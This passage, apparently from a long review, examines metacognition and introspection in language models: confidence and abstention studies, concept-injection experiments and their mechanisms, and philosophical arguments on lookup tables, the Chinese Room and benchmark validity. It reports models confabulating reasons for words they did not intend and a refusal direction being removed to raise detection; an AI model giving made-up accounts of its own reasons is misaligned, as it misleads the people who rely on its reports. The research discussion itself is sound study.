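In the help-seeking task, a right answer earned one point without a hint and half a point with one, and declining earned a quarter of a point. Sonnet answered 98.6% of the items without help and averaged 0.91 points per item. It could have earned at most half a point with a hint, so answering directly was usually the best choice. Cacioli nevertheless describes this behavior as monitoring without regulating.

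Accuracy and monitoring are almost unrelated in the battery paper, with a correlation of 0.16, yet the paper describes their rankings as largely inverted. The supporting evidence it cites is the finding that Cacioli later withdrew. A model with a gap of zero may still have information about its errors. Gemini may have had such information and kept its answers anyway, perhaps because its training discouraged retractions.

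### Does confidence only follow difficulty?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models and disagree about whether models have it. One reason is that confidence can track errors without any self-monitoring.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. A program that recognises the two kinds and assigns 95% confidence to the easy ones and 45% to the hard ones would be perfectly calibrated. Its ROC area would be 0.80, similar to those of real models. Yet it would have no information about how the model worked on any particular question.

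Confidence could also come directly from the evidence for an answer. If one option seems much more probable than the others, the model can answer confidently without separately assessing its own state. Researchers call this a first-order account of confidence. The ideal observer behind meta-d' works this way, so a good meta-d'/d' ratio is consistent with the account.

Ackerman's controls for topic, length and other visible features address the simplest version of the objection. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used a stricter control. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence, then asked the questions again with the option to abstain. They measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They also controlled for each question's topic and wording, and for how easily a search could find relevant information.

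GPT-4o's earlier confidence still predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other factor. So GPT-4o did not abstain merely because it usually got that kind of question wrong. But a success rate over 20 runs is a rough measure of difficulty, and confidence may reflect differences that the success rate misses.

GPT-4o also used its confidence inefficiently. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. If the option to abstain didn't change its underlying answers, about 60% of those it withheld were right. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option. By contrast, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov, 2026) found that multimodal models abstained almost optimally,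 raising the accuracy of their remaining answers to near the maximum.

To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained 66.5% of the time when they shifted the activations towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when they shifted them towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers found the direction of the shift by comparing cases where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it only slightly preferred one. The direction may therefore partly represent the inclination to abstain.

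A model's stated confidence provides better evidence that abstention depends on more than the strength of the answer. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers consider this consistent with a separate self-evaluation but not proof of one.

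*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced where Gemma's stated confidence comes from. Token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in it, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a low-confidence case, Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changing activations just before the answer had no such effect.

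Gemma's confidence therefore depends on the answer and not only on how hard the question looks. But the answer was part of the prompt in these experiments, and Gemma may have assessed how well the answer fitted the question. It could do the same with someone else's answer, so its confidence may come from checking the answer rather than from monitoring its own processing.

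## Whether models can detect their own internal states

Anyone who reads a question and an answer can judge how well the answer fits the question. To show that a model monitors itself, researchers need it to report something that the text doesn't reveal.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for self-monitoring in a strong sense: privileged access and second-order representation.

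A system has privileged access to its own state if it has information about that state that nobody could get from its inputs and outputs. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give hunger as an example. A person knows they are hungry without watching themselves, while other people have to judge from how the person looks or what they say.

A second-order representation is an internal state that represents another internal state. For example, "I am guessing about this review" describes the model's own processing, whereas "This review is negative" describes only the review. A language model uses its activations for everything it does, including classifying reviews, and nobody takes that as evidence that it monitors them. Singh and colleagues compare second-order representation to reflection in computer programming. An ordinary program uses the values in memory,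 but a program with reflection can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

### Predicting oneself

In *Looking inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers. They trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which suggests that it had some information the behaviour didn't supply.

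A model can have privileged access to its own answers without representing its own processing. Suppose a model has to predict whether its answer to a sum would be an even number. It can work out the sum internally and check whether the last digit is even. An outsider can't see that calculation, so the model has privileged access, but everything it represents is about the sum.

Siyuan Song and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. They found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. Binder's result could therefore be the extreme case of this effect. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves best but calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading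 models do have privileged access to how they tend to respond, though success on one task doesn't automatically carry over to others.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report what drives their decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom weighed five attributes of some product. Someone buying a flat might give size a weight of 70 and street noise a weight of −20. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100. The training text contained only the resulting choices, not the weights themselves.

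According to Singh and colleagues, the models learned the weights well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the intended weights and those behind their choices. In a separate conversation, the models reported how much each attribute mattered, and their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. Untrained versions, which had to guess, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about buyers doesn't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75 in areas the further training had not covered.

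This is good evidence that a model can report facts about itself that it never read. But training could have stored the fact "size matters a lot to this buyer" alongside the habit of choosing large flats. The model would recall that fact when asked, without observing any decision, just as people can know they dislike coriander when there is none around. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

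Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could tell, after writing a sentence, whether its sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is) was high or low. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song and colleagues then asked models for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The models usually reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text guessed the temperature just as well, so the task didn't require access to the first model's internal state.

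The temperature is an odd thing to ask about, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could only infer it, perhaps by comparing the words that came out with the words it had predicted. The result shows that these models didn't make that comparison successfully, but it provides little evidence about states inside the network.

### Labels taken from activations

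Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) asked models about their activations more directly. They ran sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" through a model and recorded the activations. They then used a linear probe, trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, to label each recording 0 or 1. When they showed the model a list of the labeled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one, it did much better than chance. They took this as evidence that the model could monitor its activations.

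The labels came from the activations, but a reader may be able to work them out from the sentences alone by noticing that kind acts have one label and cruel acts the other. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still picked out a definite direction in the activations, but it had no moral meaning. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

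Ji-An's group had also made labels from the main ways the activations varied, without using any moral categories. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the network's initial representations of the sentences' words, before it processes them in context. The classifiers did at least as well as the models.

They found the same in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, the model has learned, for example, that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt gives it as Rome. The model then has to predict a label for how strongly its activations favour one of the two answers. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the one in the prompt. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a contradiction, scored 50% and 55%. The classifier may have relied on how common the names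 are, since models recall facts about common names more reliably.

So these tests don't require privileged access, but the models may still have it. The experiment with shuffled labels is weaker evidence against such access than it seems. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B represents a word with about 4,000 numbers, and finding an arbitrary direction in a space that large could take thousands of labelled examples, even for a system that could read all its activations.

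### Raising a hidden score

In neurofeedback, a person lies in a scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen grow. The circle's size depends on some pattern of brain activity, but nobody tells the person which one. With practice, people learn to produce the pattern anyway.

Ji-An and colleagues had adapted this to language models and reported that models could control their activations. But their models could succeed by writing a kind sentence when the examples with the desired label were kind. Aoki and colleagues therefore made the model write the same sentence every time. A session went like this:

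1. The researchers tell the model to maximise a score, but to output only a given sentence.
2. The model writes the sentence, and a linear probe reads from its activations a probability p that the sentence is, say, positive in tone.
3. The model sees a score of 100p, rounded down. In other sessions it sees 100 minus that score, or a random number.
4. This repeats for 50 turns.

If the model can learn what raises the score and act on it, p should end up higher in sessions that reward a high p than in sessions that penalise it. An outsider reading the conversation sees only one sentence and a list of numbers.

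The experiment covered four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, five layers in each, and three properties: tone, moral acceptability and truth. For each combination, the researchers tested both the probe's output and the model's own verdict on the sentence, for a total of 120 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in the right direction in 45 of them, but it was always small, at less than half a standard deviation. Tone accounted for 24 of the 45 and truth for only 8. Qwen3-8B showed the effect in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3-32B in 6.

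Chance is very unlikely to produce 45 significant results after the researchers' correction for multiple tests, so the effect is real, but it might not show that the model controls its internal states. A score of 90 is good news, which could make the next sentence in the conversation register as more positive. If p tends to be above one half, sessions that reward a high p also display higher scores, and p would rise further without the model trying to raise it. This explanation would fit the concentration of results in tone, though nobody has tested it.

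The negative part of the result is also limited. The models ran without their thinking mode and could write only the sentence, so they could not note what they had tried. A system might also detect its internal states without being able to change them, as people feel hunger but cannot switch it off.

### Concept injection, step by step

Lindsey put a model into a known state and checked whether it reported the change, instead of asking about whatever state it happened to be in.

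To get a pattern for "bread", he records the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. He then tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On some trials he adds the pattern at one layer while the model reads the question and replies:

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern for "bread"

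He adds nothing on the other trials. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept.

The order matters because of what Lindsey requires of introspection. He has four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is right.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that says it is a transformer because it learned to say so is accurate but not grounded.
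- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and not through the model's own output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its state before it puts it into words.

The internality requirement excludes reports that a model bases on reading its own output. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "amphitheaters" into Claude Opus 4.1, which replied that it detected nothing and that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It then stopped, called this odd and reported an injected thought. The evidence it used was in its own sentence, where anyone else could have read it.

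Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A true false-alarm rate as high as 3% could still produce that result, so a successful report is at least 0.20/0.03, or about 7, times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is very weak evidence that there was no injection, because it is about 0.8 times as likely with an injection as without one.

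Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often, which suggests that injection does not simply push it towards saying yes. He also tested whether the model reported a detection only because doing so let it mention the injected concept. He used a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could say no and still mention the injected one. The detection rate stayed at 18%.

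In another experiment, he doesn't tell the model about injections. He writes the word "bread" into the model's side of the conversation, where it makes no sense, and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Normally the model apologises and calls the word an accident. If he injects "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often says it meant the word and makes up a reason. Injecting an unrelated word doesn't have this effect, and neither does injecting "bread" afterwards. So the model's answer depends on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word suits the text. This is good evidence of grounding and internality, although the reasons the model gives are as unreliable as those of the shoppers who chose stockings by position.

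Lindsey argues only indirectly that models meet the fourth criterion. A model with an impulse to say "bread" can complete "I am thinking about..." without having detected the impulse. To answer yes to a question about injected thoughts, it has to detect that the impulse is out of place.

### Three-quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, although there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection.

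When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. A model that could partly identify an injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "river" for "ocean". Qwen's wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts.

The right names seem to have a different source. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it reported an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the injected concept much less if the injection had been at the later layers. Right names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With an injection at layer 35, the wrong guess "apple" typically appeared after about 12 words and the right concept after about 43. This suggests that the model detects a disturbance early and guesses what it is, and that the continuing injection sometimes shifts the guess to the right word. Lindsey had said that the naming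 was unsurprising once the model had detected something.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls gave more reason for doubt. At many layers, injection made Qwen say yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it passed that control, 29% of the time it said it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do seem able to introspect. But some of its 53.9% yes rate on that question presumably reflects the same willingness to agree to strange claims.

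### Injected or suggested?

An injection alters the model's activations and makes its state unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, both happen on exactly the same trials, so he can't tell which one the model detects. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, where the prompt started with a long rant telling the model that it was obsessed with, for example, sushi.

When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", the models often called these trials injections. Llama-3.1-8B did so 32.9% of the time, against 35.8% for real injections and 19.6% when nothing had happened. That may be a fair answer to a bad question, since "nothing" is hardly right either. The researchers therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as a third option. In one version of this test, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

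| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Suggested a concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the model reported interference, it labeled the interference an injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a suggestion, so it had very little information about the source. Rewording the prompt did not improve this, and the other models did no better.

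This undermines the claim that the models detect injections as such, but it is weaker evidence that they have no access to their states. A model can spot a paragraph that tells it to bring up sushi in every response just by reading it, yet Llama reported no interference on 55% of those trials. Its errors there were therefore not only failures of self-monitoring. The reported results for this model also come from injections at layer 2 of 80, where its detection was most accurate. A change so close to the input may affect the rest of the network much as a change in the text would. Lindsey's injections worked best much deeper in the network.

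Defenders can also argue that the critics tested less capable models. Singh and colleagues used open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. In Lindsey's experiments, the two most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. But he found no strong link between capability and performance among the other models, and the models Lederman and Mahowald tested were not small. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so none of these results show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

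### A rule that prints "I was altered"

Singh and colleagues argue that even a model that passed the test with three options and never made a mistake might not represent its own states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule has privileged access, since nobody can see the size from outside, and it could be perfectly accurate. But it only responds to the size of the activations and doesn't represent the system's processing.

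If a layer's activations have size h, and someone adds a pattern of size v at an angle θ to them, the new size is

√(h² + v² + 2hv cos θ)

In an invented example, h = 100, v = 60 and the threshold is 110. A pattern at right angles (cos θ = 0) raises the size to about 117, so the rule prints its sentence. A pattern that points slightly backwards (cos θ = −0.3) leaves the size at 100, so the rule prints nothing, although the injection was just as large. Some ordinary text might also raise the size to 120 and trigger the rule. Trials like these can show whether a system responds to the alteration or only to the size.

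Real models don't seem to use this particular rule. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 reported random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a concept pattern at strength 8, four times the strength used in his main experiments. But the argument applies to any cue that accompanies an injection, however complicated.

Singh and colleagues suggest two checks that would strengthen the evidence, besides separating the cue from the alteration. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should also respond to other kinds of abnormality, and the rest of the system should use it, for instance to hedge answers or correct course. The evidence so far on the second check is discouraging. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to detect injections and found that this ability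 was separate from the ability to resist an injection's influence.

Much of this dispute depends on how strictly one defines introspection. Lindsey's criteria are mostly functional, and Singh and colleagues say they don't attribute the strong notion to him. They object that readers may infer too much from a phrase like "introspective awareness", the same complaint McDermott made about wishful mnemonics. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by contrast, counts the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the injected state. Under that definition, models that confuse injections with suggestions may still be introspecting, though crudely.

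### Evidence carriers and gates

Studying the network's internals is more useful than arguing over accuracy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections of 500 concepts.

They found two kinds of features, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates are active by default and push the model to answer "No". Evidence carriers, which number in the hundreds of thousands, become more active as an injection gets stronger. Each responds to disturbances in a certain direction, and together they suppress the gates so that the model can report an injection.

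To test this, the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gates into runs without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on how often the model named the concept when the researchers began its reply for it. That rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting and naming therefore depend on largely separate processes, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour alone.

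Detection also involves more than pushing the model towards answering yes. Among pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, a pattern and its exact opposite both triggered detection 23.3% of the time, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction in the activations.

The mechanism seems to come from later training, not from learning to predict text. The Google model trained only to predict text reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. In another model, whose developers released versions from each training stage, accurate detection appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

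Gemma can also detect more than it normally reports. At a low injection strength, removing the direction that makes it refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald likewise found that when their models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did with no injection, but later layers suppressed this signal. So a low detection rate is poor evidence of how much information a model has about its state.

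These results show that detection isn't an artefact of the question, but they don't establish second-order representation. Many of the gates are active around negative answers in general, and some of the evidence carriers respond to interjections and changes of subject in ordinary text. Together they look more like ordinary machinery for detecting that something doesn't fit, which also responds to injections, than a part of the network that monitors the rest. This resembles the threshold rule, but with a very large number of cues instead of one. Whether these features represent the model's own state or only respond to it would depend on what else the model uses them for.

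### Monitoring the monitoring

Monitoring is recursive if it can also monitor itself. A system with one level of monitoring detects disturbances in its processing, while a second level would monitor that detection and could register, for example, that it tends to miss certain disturbances. Metacat does this in a very small way when it detects that its attempts to break out of a repetition have failed.

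The experiments on injected concepts test whether a model reports a disturbance, but not whether it has any information about how reliable its reports are. That reliability does vary by concept. Gemma detects "trees" 97% of the time and never detects "monuments".

Researchers could ask the model how sure it is each time it denies detecting an injected concept. If it were less sure after missing "monuments" than after a trial with no injection, it would seem to be monitoring its own monitoring. But a weak disturbance could lower its confidence directly, as a hard question can, without this second level of monitoring.

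The gates allow a sharper test of whether a model monitors its own detection. Copying suppressed gates into an undisturbed run makes Gemma report an injection when the evidence carriers have registered nothing. A model that monitored its detection might then add that it had no grounds for the report. Without such monitoring, it would have no reason to retract the report and, if asked to explain it, might make up a reason, as Claude did for saying "bread".

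## What tests of behaviour cannot settle

A rule that prints "my activations were altered" could be right every time without representing the system's own processing. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine with the same defect for conversation in general. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not being clever. His argument runs as follows:

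1. In a typed conversation of fixed length, say an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. In principle, a large team could therefore list every string in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could search this list. If a judge types A, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second line, B. If the judge then types C, it finds one that begins with A, B and C, and so on.
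4. The machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, so it has the capacity in question.
5. But the machine only looks things up, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

He concludes that the capacity isn't enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces its replies.

Researchers usually try to expose imitation by finding a case that the imitator hasn't stored. Block's hypothetical machine stores a response for every case that can come up in an hour-long test, so no choice of questions would expose it.

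The last premise is the most debatable. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) asks where the table would come from. Suppose an automatic procedure takes an accurate computer model of a person and replaces its loops, step by step, with longer and longer lists of if-then statements. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, the final program is equivalent to Block's table. No step changes what the program would reply, and McDermott sees no point at which it stops being intelligent.

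The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since a man who loses one hair at a time can still go bald. If reasoning means using a method that carries over to new cases, the reasoning arguably took place during the rewriting, and the table only stores the results. But McDermott does show that a lookup table can come from a nontrivial process.

### The size of the table

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

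10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish. Block considers an estimate that 10³⁰ sentences of 20 words are grammatical, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of those make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰.

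Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. This is a good answer, but it limits what the argument shows about real systems. If nobody can build the table, then a real machine that passes a long, varied test is not using one. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how critics used this point against a similar argument by John Searle. They said that to explain how a compact program could pass, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. The paper calls this reply extremely interesting, but takes no position on whether a program's size could determine whether it has a mind.

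### How many tricks make a method?

The more realistic alternative to reasoning is a large set of shallow rules. Block suggests combining a small table with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

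McDermott objects that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Suppose the judge gives a name and asks for it later. A pure lookup table needs a separate branch for every possible name, whereas a program can store the name and insert it when needed. This trick is also a simple form of memory, and a program with enough such tricks may no longer be an alternative to reasoning.

Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?*, uses addition to find where the change happens. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums by following a book. Levesque compares four books:

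| | Method | Stored sums | Stored sums needed for 21 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | Look up the whole list | 10²⁰⁰ | 10²¹⁰ |
| Book B | Add one digit at a time | 100 | 100 |
| Book D | Add two digits at a time | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Book C | Add whole numbers in pairs | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B is adding, even if they have never heard of addition, while someone who uses Book A is not. Someone who uses Book C is adding too, despite its enormous table, because they also take the problem apart, look up the pieces and combine the results. Books B, C and D are easy to adapt to longer lists, whereas Book A would need ten billion times as many entries to handle one more number.

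This suggests that a language model's shallow rules amount to a method of reasoning when they combine to solve problems whose answers the model has not stored, and when longer problems of the same kind take more steps but not more rules. A sceptic who accepts that the rules are this general is already describing reasoning. If the sceptic says the rules are narrower, we should expect the model to fail on some problems of the same kind, as GPT-4 did when it solved the Alice problem with one pair of numbers but not with another.

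Levesque then argues that if nobody can fake sums of twenty numbers, nobody can fake unrestricted conversation, which is far more complex. This step is less convincing, because a sum has one right answer, while a judge of conversation accepts many different replies and may overlook an evasive one, as ELIZA's users did. The argument from size is strongest for problems with a huge number of cases and an exact check on every answer, and much weaker when people only judge whether a text sounds thoughtful.

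### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Levesque's target was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. He follows the instructions and returns answers that convince people outside that someone in the room knows Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces his case to the claims that brains cause minds and that rules for manipulating symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning.

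One reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man in it does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque doubts this, because whether the man would understand depends on the book. Someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, and memorising a realistic book for Chinese might similarly teach someone Chinese.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares mental states to doorstops, which are defined by what they do. On this view, Searle is wrong to treat a simulation of thinking as a mere imitation. A simulated calculation is a real calculation because it reaches a real sum by real steps, whereas a simulated storm makes nobody wet. If reasoning is like calculation in this respect,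 a good enough simulation of reasoning is also reasoning.

The functionalists seem right about reasoning in the sense of a process that carries over to new cases. But Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something, and a program could reason in the functionalists' sense without having either.

Experiments on language models can't decide between Searle's view and functionalism, because both predict the same results, giving each result a likelihood ratio of 1. Searle's argument starts by granting that the program's answers are perfect. Evidence about the internal process doesn't help either. When critics proposed a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, he replied that a man could do the same with valves and water pipes, and that nothing there would understand Chinese. He would presumably say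 the same of the steps Claude takes from Dallas to Austin, or of Gemma's detection of injected concepts.

### From a score to an ability

Even people who set this dispute aside have to explain why a score on a reasoning test should count as a measurement of reasoning. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

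*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares several accounts of what could justify this step. On the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to tasks and other abilities. A test is valid if its scores show the relations the network predicts. On the inferential account, which Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score.

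Freiesleben prefers the nomological account and applies it to reasoning. A researcher starts with a theory of human abilities in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. Each task then needs its own test. The test items must represent the task well, which Long and colleagues' letter puzzles do not, because they use only one altered alphabet. Two tests of the same task should give similar results. If people use a score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the score should predict how well the model fills them in.

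The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. The theory predicts that it will rise with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If models' scores don't fit this pattern, either the tests are bad or the theory is wrong for language models, and there is no simple way to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

Kearns's work reveals a difficulty with this method. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can correlate across models because both track size. Researchers can correct for this with a standard formula:

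correlation apart from size = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with size. In an invented example, two reasoning tests correlate at 0.75, and each correlates with size at 0.85. After controlling for size, the correlation between the tests is only 0.10. But this correction may remove too much, because larger models may reason better. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores, with measurement error. The statistical model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size.

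The nomological account is useful for designing a set of tests, but the inferential account seems better suited to interpreting a single test's results. A high ARC score supports the conclusion that a model will solve more puzzles of that kind. It gives much less support to claims of humanlike abstraction, because some models used rules about colour codes. Freiesleben objects that the inferential account explains too little about what reasoning is.

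Neither account requires evidence about how a model produces its answers. A third, causal account does, because it requires that the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far found mechanisms only for narrow behaviours such as addition. But correlations between scores can't settle whether a model reasons or imitates reasoning, because that is partly a question about causes.

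### Leaks, practice and unequal conditions

Kearns lists several problems that distort scores, including contamination, selective reporting by companies and errors in the answer key. Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers. This works for errors that are independent and go in both directions, but contamination nearly always raises scores. If a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it will score

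0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%

and averaging ten tests with the same leak will still give 70%.

Practice on a test's format is harder to judge than leaked answers. A developer who trains a model on millions of ARC-like puzzles has not leaked any answers, and the model may have learned a method that works on new puzzles. Its score is then good evidence of skill at such puzzles, but weaker evidence of a general ability to find rules. A private set of puzzles in the same format would expose memorised answers, but detecting the effect of practice requires a test of the same ability in a different format.

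Scores also depend on tools and effort. The software around GPT-6 Astra made a large difference to its score on ARC-AGI-3, as did access to Python for o3 on ConceptARC images. These scores measure a model together with its setup, so a comparison between two models means little if one had a better setup.

People are often tested under different conditions from models. For example, they saw pictures instead of tables of numbers on ConceptARC, and had fewer attempts than the models on ARCANA. Researchers could equalise some of these conditions, but not all. A person who had to read a large ARC grid as 900 digits would probably do much worse, and their score would be a poor measure of their ability to find rules.

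### Gullible judges and chauvinist judges

Block worried that human judges might accept a mindless program because it talks like a person, or reject an intelligent machine because its style is machinelike. People make both mistakes with language models. They may credit a model with checking its work because it writes "wait", although the check may have no effect on the answer. They may also deny that a model can add because it doesn't carry the one.

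Block's example of the second mistake is a visit from Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians aren't intelligent. This is consistent with his argument about the lookup machine, because he rules out one kind of process without requiring any other. Millière and Rathkopf make much the same point about language models when they complain about mechanistic chauvinism.

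A test can also be unfair because it requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a person and a model each find the right rule for 90% of puzzles, but the person then draws the answer correctly 95% of the time and the model only 50%. The person will score about 86% and the model 45%, although they are equally good at finding rules. Researchers can check for this by scoring the rule separately, as Beger and colleagues did, or by removing the extra demand. But removing it can bias the test in the opposite direction. A model that only has to choose between two answers may succeed by using a shortcut that would not have helped it produce the answer.

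### Would people pass?

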